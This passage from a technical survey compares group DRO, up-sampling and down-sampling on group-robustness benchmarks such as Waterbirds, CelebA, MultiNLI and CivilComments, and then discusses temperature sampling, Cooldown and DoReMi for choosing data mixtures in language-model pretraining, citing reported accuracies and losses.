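Neither Cao and colleagues' permuted test nor Zhang and colleagues' main comparisons include a method that trains against the worst class mix. *Distributional Robustness Loss for Long-tail Learning* (2021) applies worst-case training to long-tailed images and reports the best accuracy on CIFAR-100 at all three ratios it tests. But it trains against the worst case over possible features within each class, not over class mixes, and its test set is balanced across classes. Its simple up-sampling and re-weighting baselines reach 33.4% and 34.0% accuracy, which match Cao and colleagues' results for rebalancing from the start, the weakest version of both remedies.

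Zhang and colleagues report results for each expert separately, which allows a rough calculation of how much accuracy a worst-case choice would lose. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-LT.

| Model | Common | Medium | Rare | Even test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward expert | 68.8% | 43.7% | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Uniform expert | 65.5% | 50.5% | 33.3% | 53.9% |
| Backward expert | 43.4% | 48.6% | 53.9% | 47.3% |
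| All three, equal weights | 67.0% | 56.7% | 42.6% | 58.8% |

If the test set could contain any mixture of the three groups, a worst-case rule would select the backward expert, because its lowest group accuracy is 43.4%, against 33.3% for the uniform expert. On an even test set, however, the backward expert is 6.6 points less accurate than the uniform expert. Compared with the equal-weight combination, it is 0.8 points better in the worst case but 11.5 points worse on the even set. Real worst-case training could find a better model than any of these, but the calculation shows how much accuracy can be lost by guarding against every mixture when moderate mixtures are more likely.

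*DirMixE* is a compromise between average and worst-case training. It draws many possible test mixes from a chosen distribution, computes the logit-adjusted loss for each, and minimises the mean loss plus a penalty on the mixes whose loss is above the mean. If three mixes have losses of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the mean is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.3²/3 = 0.03 times a tuning constant, whereas worst-case training would use only the 0.9. A version for foundation models has a small set of trainable parameters for each expert. The method does not need a single test mix, but someone must still choose the distribution of mixes, and a mix that is rarely drawn has little influence on the model.

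## Benchmarks with known groups: group DRO against simple balancing

The long-tailed image experiments left out worst-case training over class mixes, but a separate family of benchmarks includes it. Every training example in them has a group label, so group DRO, up-sampling by group and down-sampling by group can all use the same information about the training data. Experimenters score the models by worst-group accuracy.

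### Group sizes in four data sets

Most studies use the same four data sets: Waterbirds and CelebA, which contain images, and CivilComments and MultiNLI, which contain text. The attribute that splits each class into groups is the background in Waterbirds, gender in CelebA, and a negation word in the second sentence in MultiNLI. In CivilComments it is any mention of a gender, race, religion or LGBT identity. The training counts come from LaBonte and colleagues.

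| Data set | Class | Training examples by attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird | 3,498 on land, 184 on water |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird | 56 on land, 1,057 on water |
| CelebA | Not blond | 71,629 women, 66,874 men |
| CelebA | Blond | 22,880 women, 1,387 men |
| CivilComments | Not toxic | 148,186 without an identity term, 90,337 with one |
| CivilComments | Toxic | 12,731 without an identity term, 17,784 with one |
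| MultiNLI | Contradiction | 57,498 without negation, 11,158 with negation |
| MultiNLI | Entailment | 67,376 without negation, 1,521 with negation |
| MultiNLI | Neutral | 66,630 without negation, 1,992 with negation |

The class imbalance ratio is 3.3 in Waterbirds, 5.7 in CelebA and 7.8 in CivilComments, while the MultiNLI classes are equal in size. In Waterbirds, the background strongly predicts the class, as 95% of each class appears on its usual background. In MultiNLI, 76% of the sentence pairs with a negation word are contradictions, but only 7% of all pairs contain one.

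The smallest groups are also small in the test sets. CelebA's test set has 180 photographs of blond men, so one more error lowers the accuracy on that group by 0.56 percentage points.

### Up-sampling with weights that follow the loss

Sagawa and colleagues train group DRO by repeating four steps:

1. Pick a group uniformly at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size.
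3. Rescale the weights of all groups so that they sum to one.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, with the gradient multiplied by the group's weight.

Suppose there are two groups, A and B, with starting weights of 0.5, losses that stay at 0.2 and 0.8, and η = 0.1. After one draw from each group, B's weight is 1.06 times A's. After 20 draws from each, it is 3.3 times A's, with weights of 0.77 for B and 0.23 for A. If training then brings B's loss below A's, the ratio starts to fall.

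The first step draws every group equally often, so if the weights never changed, the algorithm would be ordinary up-sampling by group with a smaller learning rate. Group DRO adds only the weights that change with the loss, so comparing it with up-sampling shows what those weights contribute.

An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at every step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings and changed the group weights gradually instead. For convex losses, they prove that the error after T steps shrinks like 1/√T, with a bound that grows with the number of groups. Training with their method takes less than 5% longer than plain SGD for the same number of epochs.

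### Failure without strong regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the two image sets and BERT on MultiNLI. They first trained to convergence with the usual settings, then tried an L2 penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual size, and finally stopped training after one epoch for images or three for text. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Training | Waterbirds: average loss | Waterbirds: group DRO | CelebA: average loss | CelebA: group DRO | MultiNLI: average loss | MultiNLI: group DRO |
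|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With the usual settings, group DRO and average-loss training both classified at least 99% of every group's training examples correctly. Group DRO then has almost no loss left to redistribute, as the theory of training predicts. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that it does no better than average-loss training with these settings, although it was 17 points ahead on Waterbirds.

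Regularisation lowered the worst-group accuracy of average-loss training on the image sets. When a network cannot fit every example, the average loss is lowest if the errors fall on the rare groups. On Waterbirds, average-loss training with the strong penalty got only 36% of the worst group's training images right, against 97.5% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, only early stopping helped, and stronger L2 penalties did not.

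Models still generalised worse on small groups than on large ones. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the small group gets more weight. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by three points.

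They then compared group DRO with up-sampling by group. They tuned the L2 penalty and the stopping time for every method, and the adjustment C only for group DRO.

| Data set | Average accuracy: average loss | Average accuracy: up-sampling | Average accuracy: group DRO | Worst group: average loss | Worst group: up-sampling | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
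| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the image sets, up-sampling achieved most of the gain. Group DRO's lead on CelebA amounts to ten photographs of blond men, about one and a half standard errors. Its lead on Waterbirds may come from the adjustment, since the unadjusted models reached only 84.6% and 86.0%, though in a smaller hyperparameter search. The 13-point lead on MultiNLI is too large for sampling error or the adjustment to explain.

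### The same tuning budget for seven methods

Idrissi and colleagues repeated the comparison with wider tuning. For each method and data set, they tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, L2 penalty, batch size and any method-specific settings, and ran each combination five times. They chose the combination and stopping epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

One of the seven methods, Just Train Twice, needs no group labels in training. It trains a first model briefly, then trains a second on data with many copies of the examples that the first one misclassified. The next table gives worst-group accuracy. Its last column subtracts the drop that Idrissi and colleagues measured when they chose models by average validation accuracy, a method that needs no group labels.

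| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean | Mean, chosen without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Up-sampling by class | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Down-sampling by class | No | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% | 45.2% |
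| Up-sampling by group | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Down-sampling by group | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Group DRO has the highest mean only because of MultiNLI. On the other three data sets its mean is 81.3%, the same as up-sampling by group and below the 82.2% of down-sampling by group. The differences between the three methods are not statistically significant on any of those three data sets.

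Average-loss training also scored 22 points higher on Waterbirds and 32 points higher on CelebA than in the earlier study. Both teams used a ResNet-50 and chose models by worst-group validation accuracy, so the wider search is the most likely reason. The 2019 results therefore overstate how much of the improvement requires group DRO or balancing.

Down-sampling by group used only 224 photographs from Waterbirds, 3% of CelebA, 4% of MultiNLI and 19% of CivilComments. An epoch took about five minutes, compared with 39 for group DRO. Its success with so little data fits the minimax theory of down-sampling, in which the rare group limits accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that either the benchmarks are too easy or the methods that keep all the data fail to use it well. Pre-training also helps, since 224 photographs are too few to train a network to recognize birds from scratch.

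### A toy example of memorised exceptions

Idrissi and colleagues use a small simulation to explain why balancing by group works. Each example has one core feature that always matches the class, one spurious feature that matches it 90% of the time in training, and 1,200 noise features. A classifier using only the core feature would misclassify about one example in 10¹¹. But the spurious feature has four times the scale, so a model learns it faster.

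Logistic regression trained on the average loss uses the spurious feature to classify the 90% of examples where that feature predicts the class. It fits the rest using the noise features, which are numerous enough to identify individual training examples. The model therefore fits the training data perfectly but does badly on new examples from the minority groups. After down-sampling by group, the spurious feature is unrelated to the class, and the model learns the core feature.

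Up-sampling by group also solves the problem, but only with careful early stopping, because worst-group accuracy falls as training continues. This decline is expected from the maximum-margin argument.

The full experiments partly support this. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with a weak L2 penalty and no early stopping, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for up-sampling by group, 10.3 for group DRO and 1.5 for down-sampling by group. But it also fell by 8.5 points for down-sampling by class, so discarding data does not always make training stable.

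They add that a short run of up-sampling resembles down-sampling, because the network has not yet seen most of the common examples. They estimate that the network sees 44% of the majority examples in CelebA in three epochs of balanced draws. By their formula, though, it sees 44% of the non-blond photographs after one epoch of class-balanced draws and 83% after three, so the resemblance holds only for very short runs.

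### Group labels as privileged information

Choosing models without group labels lowered every method's mean. The drop was smallest for down-sampling by group, at 10.4 points, and largest for down-sampling by class, at 24.4 points. Group DRO's mean fell by 14.9 points.

Group labels were more useful for choosing a model than for training one. Up-sampling by class, with group labels only in the validation set, averaged 76.2%, while down-sampling by group, with group labels only in the training set, averaged 68.4%. Methods described as needing no group labels usually still need them to choose the learning rate and the stopping epoch, as CVaR training did. Like knowledge of the test mix, these labels are privileged information, because they identify the group on which the model will be evaluated.

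The Waterbirds validation set helps tuning even more. Sagawa and colleagues split each type of bird equally between land and water backgrounds, so the set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. A validation set of the same size with the training mix would have about 14. If the true accuracy on this group were 85%, the measured accuracy would have a standard error of almost 10 points with 14 images and 3 points with 133. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that tuning on a skewed validation set would be harder and noisier.

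The ranking of the methods also changes when the validation score ignores groups. Shen and Zhao (2025), in *Boosting Test Performance with Importance Sampling*, gave methods the group labels in training but chose the models by average validation accuracy. They also used ColorMNIST, handwritten digits in which each digit nearly always has its own colour. In the version in the table, 2% of the images break this pattern. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

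| Method | Waterbirds | CivilComments | ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 67.8% | 48.2% | 56.8% |
| Up-sampling | 80.7% | 62.2% | 92.0% |
| Re-weighting | 81.2% | 58.3% | 91.5% |
| Group DRO | 83.6% | 56.5% | 40.9% |

Group DRO was slightly ahead of simple balancing on Waterbirds, by about one standard deviation over three runs, and behind on the other two benchmarks. ColorMNIST has ten digits and ten colours, so it has 100 groups, most of them tiny. The number of groups may be why group DRO failed there, since its convergence bound gets worse as that number grows.

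On CivilComments, up-sampling also lowered average accuracy from 87.6% to 84.6%. Shen and Zhao attribute such losses to rebalancing for the wrong test mix.

Class labels may be a partial substitute for group labels in the validation set. LaBonte and colleagues chose between class-balancing methods by worst-class accuracy, and on all three class-imbalanced data sets this led to the same choice as worst-group accuracy. They compared only a few methods with every other setting fixed, which is easier than choosing among 50 combinations.

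### What happens in long fine-tuning

LaBonte and colleagues studied balancing by class, which needs no group labels in training. They fine-tuned BERT and ConvNeXt-V2, a recent image network, using standard settings, three seeds and no early stopping. On CelebA they trained for about three times as many steps as usual.

On CelebA and CivilComments, up-sampling and re-weighting by class both raised worst-group accuracy early in training, but it then collapsed and ended no higher than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe the networks over-fitted the small group within the rare class.

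The group sizes make this plausible for CelebA. Up-sampling by class draws each blond photograph about 3.4 times per epoch and each non-blond one 0.6 times. Over 20 epochs, the network sees each of the 1,387 blond men 67 times. It can memorise those faces while still learning from the 22,880 blond women to associate blond hair with women. Re-weighting shows each face less often but multiplies its loss by 5.7, with the same result.

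The collapse does not contradict Idrissi and colleagues, who found up-sampling by class to be a good method. Their best run on CivilComments stopped after about four epochs, whereas LaBonte and colleagues trained for 20. Idrissi and colleagues needed group labels to find that stopping point. The search mattered a great deal, since worst-group accuracy ranged from 68.3% down to 52.6% among the five best settings for up-sampling by class.

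Down-sampling by class avoids the repetition, but its effect depends on where the small groups are. In Waterbirds, the common class includes a small group, the 184 landbirds on water. Cutting the landbirds to match the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 landbirds on water, and worst-group accuracy falls. In CelebA, the common class has nearly equal numbers of women and men, and the only small group is in the rare class. Down-sampling there keeps all the blond men and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. Its worst-group accuracy of 74.1% was the best of the methods on CelebA.

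This rule does not explain the CivilComments result in the table from Idrissi and colleagues, where down-sampling by class reached only 51.2%. Down-sampling by class would leave about 18,960 non-toxic comments without identity terms and 11,560 with them, alongside 12,731 and 17,784 toxic ones. Those groups are close to equal in size, yet down-sampling by group scored 20 points higher with fewer comments.

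LaBonte and colleagues propose combining the two methods by discarding examples from the common class until the imbalance reaches a chosen ratio, then up-sampling the rare class to an even mix. On CivilComments, the best ratio was 3 to 1, which keeps 91,545 of the 238,523 non-toxic comments. Training then draws each toxic comment twice per epoch instead of 4.4 times. On Waterbirds, a ratio of 2 to 1 keeps about 111 landbirds on water, compared with 56 after full down-sampling.

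The mixture had the highest worst-group accuracy on both CivilComments (77.6%) and Waterbirds (81.1%), though it beat up-sampling on Waterbirds by only 1.2 points. On CelebA, it reduced the collapse but did not beat down-sampling. Aiming for the same 2 to 1 or 3 to 1 ratio by changing only how often examples were drawn, without discarding any, did worse.

Larger pre-trained models generally had higher worst-group accuracy when trained with a suitable balancing method. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as the models grew, most severely on CivilComments.

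### Choosing the groups

Group DRO and group balancing both require someone to define the groups. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, tested what happens when the definition is wrong. They gave each of four data sets (digits, chest X-rays, celebrity photographs and online comments) a misleading attribute and a second attribute with no direct link to the class.

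In the X-rays, the class is fluid around the lungs, the misleading attribute is a pacemaker, and the second attribute is sex. The presence or absence of a pacemaker matches the diagnosis for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other. In the test set, all eight combinations of diagnosis, pacemaker and sex are equally common. A network that relies on the pacemaker therefore has different error rates for men and women, and a practitioner who saw that gap might try to close it by balancing the sexes.

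Balancing by sex does not remove the misleading link between pacemaker and diagnosis. The sexes are already equally common, and the pacemaker still matches the diagnosis for 87.5% of patients after balancing. Across the four data sets, grouping by the second attribute performed worse than average-loss training in 10 of 16 experiments. Grouping by both the class and the misleading attribute raised the AUC by more than 0.07 in some cases.

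Grouping by the class and the misleading attribute did more to close the accuracy gap on the second attribute (sex, or its equivalent in the other data sets) than grouping by the second attribute itself. Accuracy on the worse of the two second-attribute groups was 70.5% without any remedy. Averaged over group DRO and up-sampling, it was 69.4% after grouping by the second attribute, 77.9% after grouping by the class and the misleading attribute, and 79.2% after grouping by all three.

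Alloula and colleagues explain the pattern by how closely re-weighting the chosen groups can reproduce the test mix. The remaining distance, measured as a KL divergence, is 0.527 before balancing and does not change with groups based on the second attribute, on the class alone or on chance. It falls to 0.113 with groups based on the class and the misleading attribute, and to zero with groups based on the class and both attributes. Across groupings, the correlation between this distance and performance had an absolute value between 0.73 and 0.97.

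Group DRO and up-sampling gave similar results for nearly every grouping, so the definition of the groups mattered more than the choice between the methods. Splitting the groups more finely did not hurt performance, and both methods tolerated errors in up to about 10% of the group labels. Sagawa and colleagues had found a similar tolerance on CelebA. They replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst original group, compared with 86.7% with the right groups and 37.8% for average-loss training.

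The experimenters built the misleading link into these benchmarks, so they knew what it was. A practitioner who sees only a gap between two groups has to find its cause first, and Alloula and colleagues advise against applying a remedy to groups that may be unrelated to that cause.

The class is often linked to the source of the data. For example, a hospital that collects notes from two sites may have many more positive cases at one of them, and a classifier can learn to recognise the site. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* tests this with three sets of texts: clinical notes labelled for drug use, clinical notes labelled for mortality, and online posts labelled for hate speech. In training, positive examples were four times as common in one source as in the other, and the test set reversed this ratio. Worst-group accuracy averaged 57% for both average-loss training and group DRO, 64% for up-sampling, and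 65% for down-sampling.

The definition of the groups may explain why group DRO appears clearly worse than the other two methods here. The toolkit extends DomainBed, a standard test suite in which group DRO treats each data source as one group. If the toolkit kept that arrangement, group DRO balanced two sources that were already equally common, while the other two methods removed the link between source and class. The experiments also cover only one strength and one direction of the training imbalance.

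### Where group DRO earned its cost

MultiNLI is the only standard benchmark where group DRO clearly beat balancing, and it did so in two independent studies. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this is because few pairs contain a negation word. In their explanation, a classifier has to learn other features anyway, so completely removing the link between negation and the label helps little.

Balancing this data set also means discarding most examples or repeating some many times. Down-sampling by group keeps 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs. Up-sampling by group draws each entailment with a negation word about 23 times per epoch and each entailment without one about once every two epochs. Group DRO can instead shift weight from a small group, once its loss is low, to whichever group is still difficult. This explanation is a conjecture, and its only direct illustration is one sentence pair that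 Idrissi and colleagues describe as cherry-picked.

Whether group DRO's lead matters in practice depends on the mix of groups in the test data. Suppose the smallest group is the one that average-loss training handles worst, and the other groups keep their relative sizes. Based on the accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues report, group DRO then has the higher overall accuracy only if the smallest group makes up more than about 12% of the test data on Waterbirds, 5% on CelebA and 12% on MultiNLI. These groups make up 1.2%, 0.9% and 0.7% of the training data. Below the break-even shares, group DRO is worth using only if errors on the smallest group matter more than other errors.

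On CelebA and MultiNLI, group DRO matched or slightly beat up-sampling's average accuracy and had higher worst-group accuracy, so its worst-group guarantee required tuning but no loss of average accuracy.

Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, study the harder problem in which the examples within a group change as well as the group shares. They say that existing methods perform about equally when only the shares change. In their version of CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wear glasses, but all of those in the test set do. In their version of CivilComments, toxic comments that mention Black people never mention white people in the training set, but always do in the test set.

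Neither group DRO nor balancing prepares a model for this, since both assume that each group looks the same in training and test. Hierarchical DRO, a 2026 extension, also guards against change within groups. For each example, it trains on the worst point within a set distance ε of the example's internal representation in the network. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 59.2% for group DRO, 65.5% for a method that retrains the last layer on balanced groups, and 72.4% for hierarchical DRO. On CivilComments the figures were 34.8%, 40.8% and 40.8%, so hierarchical DRO did no better than balanced retraining there.

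These methods have more settings to tune, and Shen and colleagues learn them from validation data, including a penalty that keeps the group weights close to equal. With losses of 0.2 on group A and 0.8 on group B, a penalty of 3 gives B a weight of 0.6, a penalty of 1 gives it 0.8, and a penalty of 0.6 or less gives it all the weight. A very large penalty turns group DRO into up-sampling by group, so learning the penalty from validation data in effect sets how far training moves from balancing towards the worst case.

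Learning the penalty alone raised worst-group accuracy to 77.0% on CelebA and 57.9% on CivilComments. Learning a separate ε for each group as well gave 82.8% and 57.4%. A grid search over the penalty and a single ε, within the same framework, reached 82.1% and 57.9%, and the differences from learning both are within the variation between the three runs. The automatic method therefore saves training runs without improving accuracy much. The comparison with the older methods is also uneven, because the new framework fits the network's internal features to group-labelled validation data. The older methods used that data only to choose settings.

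## Experiments in language-model training

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, so its pretraining data have rare groups rather than rare classes in the usual sense. Researchers call these groups domains, and a domain can be a language or a source such as Wikipedia, web pages or program code. The multilingual collection mC4 has 2,733 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Swahili, a far greater imbalance than in the image benchmarks.

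The usual remedy is temperature sampling, a form of up-sampling that draws each language with probability proportional to its size raised to the power 1/τ. Setting τ = 1 keeps the natural shares, and a very high τ draws all languages about equally. On the 900/100 data, τ = 2 gives the Bs 25% of the draws, the same as square-root weights, and τ = 5 gives them 39%.

### Up-sampling and re-weighting in translation

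Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, compare temperature sampling with re-weighting, which they call scalarization. They prove that the two methods match under full gradient descent (all the data in every step). They also prove that with random batches re-weighting has the noisier gradient, as in the theory of training, and that the difference grows with the temperature τ.

Their proof assumes that the squared gradient is equally large in every language. Without that assumption, re-weighting can instead have the smaller expected squared gradient. Suppose that only the As in the 900/100 data still have a gradient and the target is an even mix. The expected squared gradient is then 0.28 with re-weighting and 0.5 with up-sampling, because re-weighting scales the As down.

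The theory was tested on models trained to translate English into two languages at once. One language had plenty of data (Czech, with 56 million sentence pairs, or French, with 40 million), and the other, Romanian, had 600,000 pairs. With Czech and Romanian, the variance of the gradient's size between batches was 2.25 under re-weighting and 0.62 under up-sampling. Validation loss fell faster with up-sampling at all three temperatures tested (2, 3 and 5), and the difference grew with the temperature.

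With up-sampling at temperatures of 3 and 5, the model also overfitted Romanian before it had finished learning French. At τ = 5, Romanian gets 30% of the draws instead of 1.5%. After one epoch's worth of draws, the model has seen each Romanian pair about 20 times on average and each French pair about 0.7 times. Given enough iterations, re-weighting reached the same validation loss as up-sampling. Up-sampling therefore mostly speeds up training here, but it also makes the model overfit sooner.

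### Cooldown

Li and colleagues' remedy, Cooldown, samples at τ = 5 for the first half of training and at τ = 1 for the second. They tested it on translation from English into nine languages, each with 76,000 to 1 million sentence pairs, and on a language model trained on four languages from mC4. The table gives validation loss on mC4 and translation quality in BLEU points, which measure overlap with human translations (higher is better). The BLEU figures are averages of the published scores for each language.

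| Sampling | BLEU, three largest languages | BLEU, four smallest | Loss: English | Loss: Italian | Loss: Chinese | Loss: Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shares | 28.3 | 33.3 | 2.67 | 3.10 | 4.23 | 4.09 |
| τ = 5 throughout | 26.6 | 35.9 | 2.91 | 3.01 | 3.14 | 3.12 |
| Nearly equal shares | 26.2 | 35.7 | 3.02 | 2.88 | 2.76 | 3.01 |
| Scarce languages added late | 26.7 | 35.8 | 2.77 | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.26 |
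| Scarce languages dropped after a set number of repeats | 26.7 | 35.6 | 2.98 | 2.91 | 2.85 | 3.06 |
| Cooldown | 28.0 | 36.1 | 2.75 | 2.63 | 2.56 | 2.94 |

In translation, Cooldown kept nearly all of the quality on the large languages and did as well as constant up-sampling on the small ones. On mC4, natural shares gave the lowest English loss. If the other three languages count equally, Cooldown has a lower overall loss than natural shares once those languages make up about 7% of the test data. However, the paper reports Cooldown's English loss as 2.75 in one table and 2.59 in another. If 2.59 is correct, Cooldown did better than natural shares on every language, including English.

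Two schedules that gradually lowered the temperature did worse than the single drop on all four languages. In a separate translation test, lowering τ from 5 to 1 gave better results on Romanian than raising it from 1 to 5, with little loss on Chinese.

This is the reverse of deferred rebalancing, which helped on long-tailed images by training on the natural mix first and balancing at the end. One possible reason for the difference is that an image classifier must choose between classes, so the final mix determines where the boundaries between them lie. A language model can usually identify the language of a text, so finishing on mostly English should not make it predict English words in a Swahili sentence.

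The order may matter less in longer runs. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter models under four schedules, three of which began with English or a few large languages. All four schedules led to about the same final loss on the remaining languages. None began by heavily up-sampling the scarce languages, so the experiment did not directly test Cooldown.

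They also tested up-sampling in runs where English always made up 40% of the tokens. They divided the rest among 25 to 400 other languages, using either natural shares or temperature sampling, which up-samples the rarer languages. English benchmark scores were 5.5 to 7.5 points lower with temperature sampling than with natural shares, though English loss rose by at most 0.03.

Whether up-sampling is worthwhile depends on which languages the model is for. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose developers cared most about large languages. Raising τ from 1.43 to 3.33 cut perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) from 3.55 to 3.22 on low-resource text but raised it on the large languages, in one case from 7.47 to 8.42, so the developers decided not to up-sample. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a speech recogniser for more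 than 1,600 languages that was meant to support scarce languages. On those languages, training without up-sampling gave by far the worst error rates, and drawing all languages equally gave the best.

### DoReMi: worst-case training to choose the mixture

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used worst-case training to choose the shares of the domains, and then discarded the worst-case model. The method has three steps:

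1. Train a small reference model on the default shares.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO over the domains. The loss is the excess loss, meaning the proxy's loss minus the reference model's.
3. Average the domain weights over the proxy's training run, and train a large model in the ordinary way on data drawn with those probabilities.

The reference loss serves as the calibration constants that Słowik and Bottou recommend. Suppose the proxy has a loss of 3.0 on domain A and 2.5 on domain B, and the reference model has 2.9 and 2.0. Ordinary group DRO would raise the weight of A, where the proxy's loss is higher. DoReMi raises the weight of B, where the proxy has more room to improve because its loss is 0.5 above the reference model's, compared with 0.1 on A. With DoReMi's usual step size, one update from equal weights gives B about 60%.

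Xie and colleagues tested DoReMi on The Pile, a collection of text from 22 domains. They used proxy models with 280 million parameters to choose each domain's share of the training data for a model with 8 billion. Choosing the shares took 8% as much compute as training the large model. Average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than the baseline's, and the model matched the baseline's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Loss was lower than the baseline's on every domain, including those whose shares DoReMi had cut. Average loss across domains fell from 1.64 to 1.40, and the worst domain's loss fell from 1.71 to 1.46.

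The method does not generally give rare domains larger shares. It raised the share of ordinary web text from 11% to 61% and cut the share of ArXiv scientific papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. It also gives no worst-case guarantee for the large model, which is trained to minimise the average loss on a fixed mixture.

Xie and colleagues also report a comparison related to that of Li and colleagues, between a proxy model that scales the loss by the domain weights and a final model that draws data by them. When both had 1 billion parameters, the final model beat the baseline on 19 of 22 domains, and the proxy didn't beat it on any. Xie and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from the difference between re-weighting and re-sampling. But the proxy's weights also changed throughout training while the final model's stayed fixed, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the gap.

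DoReMi does not assume a particular test mix, because its uncertainty set contains every mixture of the training domains. The five tasks used to measure accuracy are not such a mixture, so the gains on them do not follow from DRO theory. On a second collection, the domain shares chosen by two rounds of DoReMi performed as well as shares that earlier researchers had tuned on downstream tasks, including some used in the test. This is good evidence that the method can replace knowledge of the target, at least on that collection.

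### Comparisons with simple mixtures

Gains were smaller and less reliable in later tests. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) compared DoReMi with simple mixtures on SlimPajama, a collection with seven kinds of text. The table also includes the mC4 test, where DoReMi did about as well as Cooldown (2.72).

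| Study | Simple mixture | Measure | Simple mixture's result | DoReMi's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, four languages | Natural shares | Mean loss (lower is better) | 3.52 | 2.73 |
| Chen, Hu and colleagues, all seven domains | Equal shares | Mean perplexity (lower is better) | 26.4 | 27.1 |
| Liang and colleagues, 6 billion tokens | Natural shares | Accuracy on MMLU, an exam-style test | 25.3% | 25.8% |
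| Liang and colleagues, 30 billion tokens | Natural shares | Accuracy on MMLU | 25.5% | 26.0% |
| *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* | Equal shares | Mean accuracy on nine tests | 35.4% | 36.5% |

Chen, Hu and colleagues also tried five smaller combinations of domains. Over all six tests, DoReMi beat equal shares three times, by at most 0.4 perplexity points, and lost three times, by 0.7, 5.3 and 6.9. They trace such failures to how these methods estimate the effect of one domain's data on the loss of another; DoReMi uses only each domain's own excess loss. However, they measure results by an equal average over domains, which a worst-case method does not try to improve.

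The MMLU gains of about half a point are weak evidence of improvement, because guessing on its four-choice questions scores 25%. In the smaller of those two runs, DoReMi also raised the loss on three of the seven domains, including program code (from 2.64 to 3.42) and Wikipedia (from 3.55 to 4.00).

*Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) compares nine existing ways to set each source's share of the training data. Rules based only on the number of tokens in each source beat both hand-tuned and learned mixtures. DoReMi's large gain on The Pile may therefore owe much to weak default shares, which The Pile's creators had set by judgement.

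Recent methods tend to define their target more explicitly. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe in *Olmix* how they chose mixtures for the Olmo 3 models. They train many small models on different mixtures, about three models per domain, and fit a regression that predicts performance on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and common-sense reasoning. They then choose the mixture with the best predicted average. With 64 domains and a 1-billion-parameter model, a version that reuses earlier results improved performance by 12.0% over natural shares. This approach needs far more information than DoReMi because it tunes the mixture on the same tasks used to evaluate it.

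*GRAPE* (2025) still optimises for the worst case, but over a list of target tasks, so it needs validation data for each one. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) criticises DoReMi and RegMix, a regression method, for fitting the validation distribution too closely, because they gave 61% and 87% of the weight, respectively, to web text. The criticism fits RegMix better, because DoReMi computes its weights from training losses.

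### Scarce sources and small trial runs

Data shares tuned on a small run can fail badly in a larger one when a useful source is scarce. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed WikiText, a 117-million-token set of good Wikipedia articles, with a large web crawl. If WikiText makes up 20% of a 4-billion-token run, the model sees each article about seven times. A trial run with the same shares but a sixteenth of the tokens does not get through WikiText even once, so it cannot reveal the harm from repetition.

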